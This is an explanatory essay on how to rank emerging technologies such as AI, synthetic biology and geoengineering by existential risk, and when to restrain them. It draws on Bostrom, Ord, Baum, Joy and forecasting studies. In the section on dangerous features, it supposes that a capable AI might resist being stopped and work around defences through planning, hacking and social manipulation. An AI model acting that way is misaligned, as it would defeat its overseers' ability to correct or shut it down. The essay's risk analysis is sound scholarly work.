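# Ranking emerging technologies by existential risk and deciding which need restraint

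## Existential risk, emerging technologies and the meaning of restraint

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Emerging technologies are those still in development, whose main effects have yet to appear. Since about 2000, philosophers, scientists and risk analysts have tried to work out which of these technologies carry existential risk, how they compare, and which humanity should pursue openly and which it should hold back. The candidates for caution usually include artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms) and geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate). People have similar hopes for nuclear fusion power but worry about it much less.

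Knowing how dangerous a technology is is not enough to determine whether restraining it would lower the total risk humanity faces. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### What counts as existential

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts a risk as existential if it could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end, or could permanently destroy much of its potential. The US Congress defined the term more narrowly in a 2022 statute, now part of the U.S. Code, as the potential for human extinction. The same statute uses a wider term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide, though humanity might still recover from them.

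The choice of definition affects which technologies belong in a ranking. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes two outcomes that an extinction-only definition misses. In one, the survivors of a nuclear war or pandemic live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. In the other, an oppressive regime uses technology to take permanent control of the world. A technology whose main danger was permanent tyranny would therefore drop out of a ranking based on the American statute. Bostrom's wider definition includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes near the level of technology it could have reached. Under that definition, a permanent ban on a sufficiently important technology could itself be an existential catastrophe.

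Bostrom gives extinction its own category, rather than just counting deaths. He relies on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger difference between the first two, but Parfit saw it between the last two, because only the third outcome prevents all future generations from existing. Greaves notes that this is contested. Theories of value that focus chiefly on effects on particular people, or give great weight to preventing suffering, may not imply that extinction is enormously bad. Anyone who holds such a theory has less reason to rank technologies by extinction risk.

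Ranking technologies by their risk of catastrophe can give a different order from ranking them by their risk of extinction, as it did in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report the median answers of its "superforecasters", people with a good record on shorter-range political and economic questions. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, was 4 per cent for nuclear weapons and 2.13 per cent for AI. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, AI ranked higher, at 0.38 per cent against 0.074 per cent for nuclear weapons.

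Calculating expected deaths from these figures requires an assumption about how many people die in a catastrophe that stops short of extinction. If such a catastrophe kills 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people, nuclear weapons account for (4% − 0.074%) × 2 billion + 0.074% × 8 billion, or about 84 million expected deaths. The same calculation for AI gives about 65 million. Nuclear weapons therefore rank first by expected deaths, although the extinction risk from AI is five times as high. But if the lesser catastrophe kills fewer than about 1.1 billion people on average, AI ranks first on both measures. Subtracting one median from another is also a rough method, and the forecasts are old, having closed in October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists gave higher figures than superforecasters, especially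 for AI, and that four months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts.

Studies also differ in what they count as "catastrophic". In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The AI specialists in the tournament gave an AI catastrophe a 0.35 per cent chance by the same year. Part of the gap may arise because different people answered at different times. But the thresholds were also far apart. The MIT study's was, for example, a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, while the tournament's was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

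### Misuse, accident and structure

Much of the research at issue is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses a technology to cause harm on purpose. Accident risk is the risk of harm that nobody intended, including harm from a system that acts outside its operators' control. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that these two categories cover only the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. It adds a third category, structural risk, for cases where a technology makes catastrophe more likely by changing the incentives of people who are neither malicious nor careless.

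Their historical example is the European railway network before 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause the First World War, according to one prominent but disputed interpretation. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Their example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If better data analysis let one state find another's hidden submarines and missiles, the second state would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

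One test of whether a risk is structural is whether it would stay roughly the same if any one person or company behaved differently. In practice, accident risks and structural risks can overlap. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the brake to prevent the crash, although early commentators had blamed the vision system. The engineers had feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The accident therefore had a structural cause, and better sensors alone would not have prevented it.

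### The unit of comparison

A ranking can compare whole fields (biology), technologies (DNA synthesis, or making DNA to order), applications of a technology (making DNA for a vaccine) or single experiments. The answers at one level do not carry over to the next. "Is biology more dangerous than AI?" is a poor question because "biology" covers too much.

Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, show that a field can promise large benefits and still include dangerous experiments. They expected advances in the biosciences to improve medicine, energy and agriculture greatly, and perhaps to lower the risk of pandemics, but some experiments in the same field worried them. In 2001 Australian researchers who were modifying mousepox, a virus normally not lethal to mice, accidentally raised its fatality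 rate to 60 per cent, even in mice immune to the original. Other teams made a strain of H5N1 influenza that could pass through the air between ferrets.

Suppose that each of a thousand projects in a field lowers humanity's existential risk over the century by one in a million, and that one further project raises it by one in ten thousand. The field as a whole lowers the risk by nine in ten thousand, so it should rank as protective. Yet the one harmful project raises the risk a hundred times as much as any other project lowers it, and the field would lower the risk more without it. A ranking of fields would hide that project, and restraining the whole field would stop the thousand beneficial projects as well.

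The risk from a technology can lie in one particular use of it. The risk analyst Seth Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, points out that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico normally did harmless scientific work. In 1974, however, astronomers used it to send a message towards a star cluster 25,000 light years away, without knowing whether a reply would help or harm humanity. The hazard can also depend on whether one assesses a single use or a whole class of technology. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though they thought this exceptionally unlikely. For nuclear weapons as a class, the danger is that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause famine.

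### Risk against a baseline

Humanity already faces some risk of existential catastrophe, and a new technology can raise or lower that risk. Technologies should therefore be ranked by how much they change it. Let *R*₀, the baseline, be the probability of existential catastrophe over some period if a technology does not arrive, and *R*₁ the probability if it does. The technology's score is *R*₁ − *R*₀.

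The score can fall below zero. According to EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls something that raises the probability of existential catastrophe a risk factor and something that lowers it a security factor. One technology can be both. Synthetic biology, for example, might add the risk of engineered pandemics while reducing the risk of natural ones, so whether it makes the world safer depends on its net effect.

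Scores for different technologies also overlap. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, describes how more capable AI worsens existing risks, including cyberattack and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Part of AI's score therefore comes from dangers that other technologies' scores also include, and adding the scores together counts those dangers twice. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* goes further, arguing that a focus on the discrete causes of existential risk is too narrow and leads people to overlook possible policies. That objection has some force, above all for structural risk, where the technology is one condition among several. Still, a government deciding whether to fund or license a particular technology needs a judgement about that technology.

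The baseline also depends on the question. A technology as a whole is compared with a world in which nobody develops it, while one laboratory's decision is compared with what everyone else will do anyway. Researchers use the term marginal risk for what a release or discovery adds to what people could already do without it. Baum gives an example from a study he contributed to with funding from the project it assessed. In 2013 the Lone Signal project began sending messages to the stars. The study concluded that the transmissions posed no significant risk, because the transmitter, as used at the time, was no stronger than the radio and television signals that already leak from Earth. The project therefore added almost nothing to any existing danger of being overheard.

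### Restraint and openness

Restraint is any deliberate limit on research, publication, development or use, ranging from partial limits to prohibition. Openness also comes in degrees. It means freely publishing results, methods, data, code or model weights (the learned numbers that make an AI system work). A laboratory can announce a result but withhold the method, or let the public use an AI model without releasing its weights.

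| Form of restraint | What it limits | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The date at which work starts or a product appears | Everything, but later |
| Funding limits | The work that a particular government or foundation pays for | The same work with other people's money |
| Review before publication | The results and methods that reach print | The research, and whatever the reviewers pass |
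| Structured access | The terms on which outsiders use a technology, without the means to copy it | Use, under conditions |
| Secrecy | The circle of people who learn the results | Development by insiders |
| Moratorium | All work of a stated kind, until a date or a condition | Neighbouring work, and the option to resume |
| Ban | All work of a stated kind, with no end date | Whatever falls outside the definition |

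These measures address different dangers. Secrecy and structured access mainly address misuse and the related problem of information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information. They do little to prevent accidents during development, because the development continues. Secrecy may even make a race worse if rivals don't know how far ahead the other side is. The measures also differ in how easily people can reverse them. Withholding a paper is easier to reverse than publishing it, because a laboratory can release the paper later but cannot take it back from people who have already read it.

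### Baum's sorting, and what it leaves undecided

Baum's 2014 paper is an early explicit attempt to sort emerging technologies by catastrophic risk. He defined a "great downside dilemma" as a choice in which success would greatly improve the human condition and failure would bring a catastrophe that could destroy civilisation. In his view, two technologies in development posed this dilemma. One was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable across a wide range of domains, as people are. The other was stratospheric geoengineering, which means injecting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. He judged that fusion power, sustainable design and space colonisation did not pose the dilemma.

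Under Baum's criterion, a technology escapes the dilemma if it does not threaten catastrophic harm to civilisation, or if it could play some part in such harm but does not significantly raise the risk above what it would be without the technology. The second condition is the baseline test in words. Baum did not say how large an increase is significant, and he placed each technology by discussion rather than calculation. His sorting omits synthetic biology, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, an Oxford policy brief also from 2014, listed alongside geoengineering, AGI and distributed manufacturing (production without central factories, as with 3D printers). The two lists agree on AGI and geoengineering, which is mild support for both, given how few people were working on the subject.

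Baum argued that how to resolve a great downside dilemma depends on the details of the downside and on what would happen otherwise, and he did not conclude that humanity should refrain from building AGI. If humanity were likely to perish from something else, a dangerous technology that could prevent this might be worth the risk. He thought nobody yet had a good answer on geoengineering. Even among the technologies he classed as safe, he advised against investing in space colonisation for now, because refuges on Earth would protect people at lower cost.

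Deciding whether to restrain a technology requires comparing the total risk with the restraint in place to the total risk without it. That depends on how dangerous the technology is, what people would have to give up, and who would comply. Baum noted that AGI needs no exotic materials and could run on any sufficiently powerful computer, so forgoing its precursors might mean giving up much of modern computing. To illustrate compliance with figures that are again invented, a technology might carry a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if everyone develops it, but 8 per cent if a moratorium binds only the careful developers and leaves the field to reckless ones. The moratorium would then increase the risk, even though the technology is very dangerous.

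Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observe in a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter that not acting is also a choice. They add that geoengineering is unusual in that not using it is feasible, and perhaps even the default. With other technologies, short-term benefits and commercial interests drive development, and restraint means stopping something already under way.

The comparison can also favour restraint where the danger is small. Baum assumed that messages to the stars are much less likely to cause a catastrophe than AGI is, though he called the point debatable. On that assumption, they would rank far below AGI by danger. But people would lose almost nothing by waiting to send a powerful signal until they understand the risk better, so the case for restraint might be stronger there than for technologies much higher on the list.

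## Features that allow a technology to threaten civilisation

Many technologies harm people, but very few could harm everyone. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) explains the difference by three layers of defence. A technology threatens extinction only if the harm it causes can get through all three. The first layer is prevention, since people tend to avoid or stop activities that hurt them. The second is response, in which people cooperate to contain a disaster before it becomes global. The third is resilience. Some people may survive a global catastrophe and rebuild, because humans live all over the planet and some groups are isolated or have several years of stored food.

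### The chance of extinction as a product

In terms of probability, the model looks like this:

chance of extinction = chance that a disaster starts × chance that it then spreads globally × chance that it then kills everyone

One disaster can be more likely than another to cause a global catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction. In an invented example, the first disaster has a 10 per cent chance of starting this century, a 10 per cent chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone if it becomes global. Its chance of causing extinction is 0.01 per cent. The second has only a 1 per cent chance of starting, but a 50 per cent chance of then becoming global and a 20 per cent chance of then killing everyone. Its chance of causing extinction is 0.1 per cent, ten times higher, but its chance of causing a global catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, compared with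 1 per cent for the first. For the same reason, superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament ranked nuclear weapons above AI for catastrophe but below it for extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives a chance of about 2 per cent that a nuclear catastrophe would kill everyone, and about 18 per cent for an AI catastrophe.

Halving any one factor halves the product. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this as part of their case for usually spending substantial sums on all three layers. The sums need not be equal, since halving one factor may cost far more than halving another. Some conditions, such as bad global governance, weaken several layers at once without threatening extinction themselves.

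Avin and colleagues proposed a different classification in 2018, for disasters that would kill a significant share of humanity. It sorts them by which of 45 critical systems they would damage, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent or mitigate it. An engineered pandemic, for example, would damage human health and spread by contagion, and governments might fail to prevent it because they could not agree on who should pay. Sorting by system helps identify shared weak points. Nuclear and volcanic winters would both destroy harvests, so food stocks help against both. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the classification can miss differences that matter for prevention, since a natural and an engineered pandemic might damage the same systems and spread in the same way but may need different policies to prevent them.

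### Six dangerous features

Self-replication mainly raises the chance that a disaster becomes global, because the damage no longer depends on how much effort someone put into starting it. An engineered virus has this feature, unlike a nuclear bomb, which explodes once. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes a scenario by the American judge Richard Posner in which one attacker infects several thousand people with a modified smallpox virus, each victim infects five or six others, and more than 100 million people have the disease within a month. If 5,000 people are infected at first and each victim infects six others, that takes six rounds of infection, or one every five days. Posner says symptoms take 12 to 14 days to appear, and at two weeks a round the same spread would take about three months. His estimate of a month looks too short, but contagion accounts for nearly all the cases on either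 timetable.

Low cost and wide access raise the chance that a disaster starts. Suppose each person with access to a weapon has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one person uses it that year is 0.01 per cent if 100 people have access and 63 per cent if a million do. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to obtain because they need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are rare and which governments can control. The Future of Humanity Institute argued in 2014 that engineering a virus might need only modest knowledge and equipment by comparison, which could bring it within reach of a single terrorist group.

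Speed matters because people need time to notice a harm, agree on a response and carry it out. A missile attack could destroy cities before governments could agree what to do. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, which leaves time to respond, but only if people notice the problem. Asbestos was in wide use before anyone realised it damaged health. A technology can also arrive too fast for institutions to adapt. Hiroshima was bombed only six years after Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons.

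Even a slow harm can become global if nobody has a defence against it. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack. Computer viruses can spread quickly, but users can disconnect their machines or download fixes over the same network that carries the virus.

Some technologies can cause harm that people cannot reverse once they notice it. An engineered organism that breeds in the wild has this feature, and so does published knowledge. An engineered crop with sterile seeds lacks it, because farmers can stop planting it.

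The last feature is the capacity to act against countermeasures. A sufficiently capable AI system might resist being stopped, whereas particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere do nothing to keep people from ending the spraying. The Future of Humanity Institute lists planning, hacking and social manipulation among the abilities in which artificial general intelligence could gain an advantage over people. Such a system could look for ways round each defence, including the isolated refuges that would protect people from most other disasters. Pathogens are an intermediate case because they evolve resistance to drugs, but without foresight. Human attackers can also plan around defences, so even technologies with no aims of their own carry some of this danger when misused.

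None of these features is necessary. Nuclear weapons don't replicate and few states can build them, but they are fast and defences against them are poor. The features also reinforce one another. For example, self-replication is much more dangerous when the copies spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

### Joy's argument and the main reply

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, mainly because of self-replication and ease of access. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that organisms, molecular machines and robots could all copy themselves, which bombs cannot. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought that with the new technologies, knowledge alone would be enough for individuals or small groups to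 cause mass destruction, and people can copy knowledge freely.

Joy also argued that the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, could separate military from commercial uses reasonably well, and could detect tests by their radioactivity. Companies were developing the newer technologies for profit, and their legitimate work might be hard to distinguish from prohibited work. Joy did not trust technical defences either. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere, made of molecular machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He concluded that the only realistic option was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain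 kinds of knowledge.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that nothing replicates independently of its surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. Artificial replicators would start out weak and would depend on specialised environments that people control. Society also organises against threats through sanitation, disease reporting, regulation and laboratories that monitor each other. Brown and Duguid compared Joy with the economist Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that by 2000 the population would have grown 256-fold and food production only ninefold. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Malthus's error gave a rationale for repressive laws against the poor, and Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating the new threats could similarly lead to a loss of civil liberties.

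This is a good reply to the claim that catastrophe follows automatically from replication, but it is weaker against deliberate misuse. The rule that deadly viruses limit their own spread describes natural evolution, and the Future of Humanity Institute argues that a designer could escape it by combining high lethality and infectiousness with a long incubation period, so that victims infect others before they die. Brown and Duguid also cite the public backlash against genetically modified food as evidence that society can slow a technology. But a boycott would not stop a terrorist group, because it doesn't depend on customers as a company does.

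Some forecasts on both sides now look wrong. Joy thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines able to build almost any product molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but no such machine exists. Brown and Duguid considered natural conversation well beyond computers and expected common sense to stay out of reach for a long time. They also cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts collectively rated the likelihood of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. Computers now converse fluently, so the part of the reply that relied on the limits of machines is much weaker.

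### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom raises the same worry about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

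He illustrates the luck with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Suppose that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have led expelled researchers to guess at the reason. Eventually many people would have known how to destroy a city, and some of them would have done it.

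Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The hypothesis therefore mainly concerns global catastrophic risk, although he also mentions a version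 restricted to existential catastrophe.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes too easy, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. The more damage a single attack can do, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one team's success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

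In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to cause the destruction. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect, giving each side a reason to fire early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of AI and deterrence involves the same incentive. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, in which emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of the expected figure of about 3°C.

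Type-0 covers hidden dangers. A physics experiment might produce "strangelets", particles of strange matter that convert the ordinary matter around them until the planet is gone. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but they could be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead because nobody suspected the danger. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway for fear of Germany, the vulnerability would have been Type-2a, since an arms agreement might have prevented the disaster.

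The table roughly matches these types to the classes Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use to sort risks by origin.

| Type | Example | Who causes the harm | Nearest class by origin | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few people who want destruction | Malicious risk | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | Safe first strike | States acting from fear or self-interest | Conflict risk | Global governance that binds powerful states |
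| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Commons risk | Global agreement, with enforcement in each state |
| 0 | Strangelets | A few people unaware of the danger | Unseen risk | Caution by the first users and by those who follow |

Bostrom also considers changing people's motives, but thinks this would do little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Halving the apocalyptic residual might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one such person, hundreds or many thousands to cause a catastrophe. Halving their number helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is 0.3 of a power of ten, so if each power of ten is equally likely, the chance of this is 10 per cent for a range covering three powers of ten and 5 per cent for a range covering six.

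### Doubts about the hypothesis and the surveillance

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Because the hypothesis sets no date, no run of safe inventions could refute it. The absence so far of a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity is still some evidence against it, since most people would have survived such a disaster and would know about it. But that evidence is limited, because few inventions so far have had anything like the power of nuclear weapons.

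One reason for doubt is that Brown and Duguid thought the step from terrible damage to the destruction of a whole society was much larger than it looks. Another is that some new technologies offer protection. Cheap, fast vaccines might make an engineered virus survivable if they came first. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable. He therefore favours differential technology development, which means trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. For instance, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He doubts that this is enough where destruction stays easier than defence for a long time.

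His general remedy is extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He argues that governments might have to build such a system in advance, because a Type-1 disaster could come with only hours or days of warning. More targeted measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, would give partial protection. If such controls can work, Joy went too far in saying that knowledge alone would be enough, since an attacker would still need someone to make the DNA.

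Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that science can be governed through research culture, professional norms and self-governance as well as by control from above. In the 1970s, for example, biologists voluntarily put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar, California, had agreed on guidelines. Norms like these can reduce accidents and may delay a dangerous discovery. They are much less useful once people outside the profession can exploit the discovery, because anyone in the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation if they could, would ignore them. Sundaram also notes that the Asilomar conference left biological warfare off its agenda.

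Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could also help despots suppress rebellion and push people into conformity, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. He thinks stronger domestic control might even increase the risk from Type-2a vulnerabilities, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on effective governments. Humanity could recover from many of the disasters that meet his 15 per cent threshold, but a global tyranny might be permanent. Someone concerned only with existential risk could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject universal surveillance, if it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than it lowered the chance of extinction.

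## Estimating and comparing the probability of catastrophe

Comparing catastrophes requires some idea of how likely each one is. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. But the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* notes that the most severe catastrophes, such as human extinction, have never happened, so their probability cannot be calculated from past events. Most of the probabilities in this field are therefore Bayesian. They express how strongly someone believes that an event will happen, given the evidence so far, and should be revised when new evidence comes in.

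*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates of the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. It also rated ten methods of producing such estimates and found that none was clearly best.

### Counting and modelling

The simplest method is to assume that an event will remain as frequent as it was in the past, which is its base rate. Researchers have done this for asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. If an event would be larger than any on record, they can extrapolate from smaller ones, for example by assuming a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold rise in the death toll reduces an event's frequency by a constant factor.

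The estimated probability of a catastrophic attack depends heavily on how much rarer attacks become as death tolls rise. Suppose attacks that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. Going from 1,000 deaths to a billion takes six tenfold increases. If attacks become three times rarer with each increase, one that kills at least a billion people will happen about every 7,300 years, but if they become ten times rarer, the interval is 10 million years. A short record of small attacks may be consistent with both assumptions.

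Another method is to multiply probabilities along a chain of events. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that research on more transmissible influenza will start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the experiments that made H5N1 influenza spread between ferrets, did the same. Beard and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both used the same simple model.

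The historical record can also mislead. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67 per cent chance that none will hit in a century, and someone who counted only impacts would probably underestimate the risk. Counting near misses as well improves the estimate. A harder problem is that nobody could observe a past event that would have prevented human beings from existing, so our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Past rates can also differ from current risks because conditions change. Laboratories have become safer, while air travel and crowded cities help diseases spread.

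Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a complicated system will fail. They start from the failure and work backwards through everything that could cause it, multiplying probabilities where several things must go wrong together and combining them where any one would be enough. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a power cut that disables both makes the laboratory about 11 times as likely to lose them together. A Bayesian network, which records how each part of a system affects the others, handles such shared causes better, but it requires many more probabilities, which the modeller has to guess when data are scarce.

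Scientists can also adapt large existing models, such as climate or influenza models. Beard and colleagues rate this method highly, provided that the people adapting the model understand it. There is no comparable model of how an advanced AI system might cause human extinction.

Some philosophers have tried to estimate the probability of human extinction without evidence about particular hazards. In the "doomsday argument", they infer it from where people alive today probably fall in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. Depending on the assumptions, the argument has given a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century, or less than a 2.5 per cent chance within 5,100 years. Even a reliable version would not help to rank technologies, because it gives one figure for all causes combined.

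### Asking people

Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45 per cent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. People tend to be overconfident in such judgements, and having their name attached to a figure makes the bias worse. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of those who had published estimates reported any training.

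A survey can average out individual errors if respondents judge independently, which is hard to arrange in a small field where people know each other's views. Multiplying the median answers to separate questions is also unreliable. Suppose three people put the chance that anyone builds superintelligent AI at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1, 50 and 90 per cent respectively. Both medians are 50 per cent, and multiplying them gives a 25 per cent chance of extinction. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 0.9, 25 and 9 per cent, with a median of 9 per cent.

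In structured elicitation, people exchange reasons before they settle on an estimate. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. How an interviewer asks a question also affects the answers. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He then asked them for a fundamental reason it was impossible, and what such a disease would have to be like, and only one still ruled it out.

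Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have a good record over short periods. They work badly for extinction because people who bet that it would happen could not collect their winnings if they were right.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments without specific evidence | Very low | Very low | High |
| Past rates and simple models | Low | Low | High |
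| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low |
| Adapted large models | High | High | Very low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Weighting people by past accuracy | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium |

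The ratings are Beard and colleagues' own informal judgements. They matter for a ranking because the method of estimating probability tends to vary with the hazard. A list that puts AI above asteroids compares an estimate based on opinion with one based on a count, and the asteroid estimate is much less likely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Still, Beard and colleagues think people cannot avoid numbers altogether, because decisions about dual-use technologies require using them to weigh one risk against another.

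### Ord's estimates

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), and are his own best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe from each of several causes over the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
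| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord reached these figures by reviewing the evidence on each hazard and making an overall judgement, rather than by using a formal model. He said this judgement drew on more than he could fit in the book. For AI, he later put the chance of people creating something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at about 20 per cent. He warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Ord also allowed for the efforts he expected people to make against the risks. His figures would have been higher if he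 had assumed, as many other forecasters do, that people will do no more than they do now.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range that scientists had considered, well below the worst case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. In the first case people had reduced the danger, while in the second they had learned that it was smaller than they feared, so a falling estimate is not enough to show that a policy has worked.

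He thought nuclear risk had gone up. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. But he said there was no known scientific pathway for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction, which is one reason his figure had been low.

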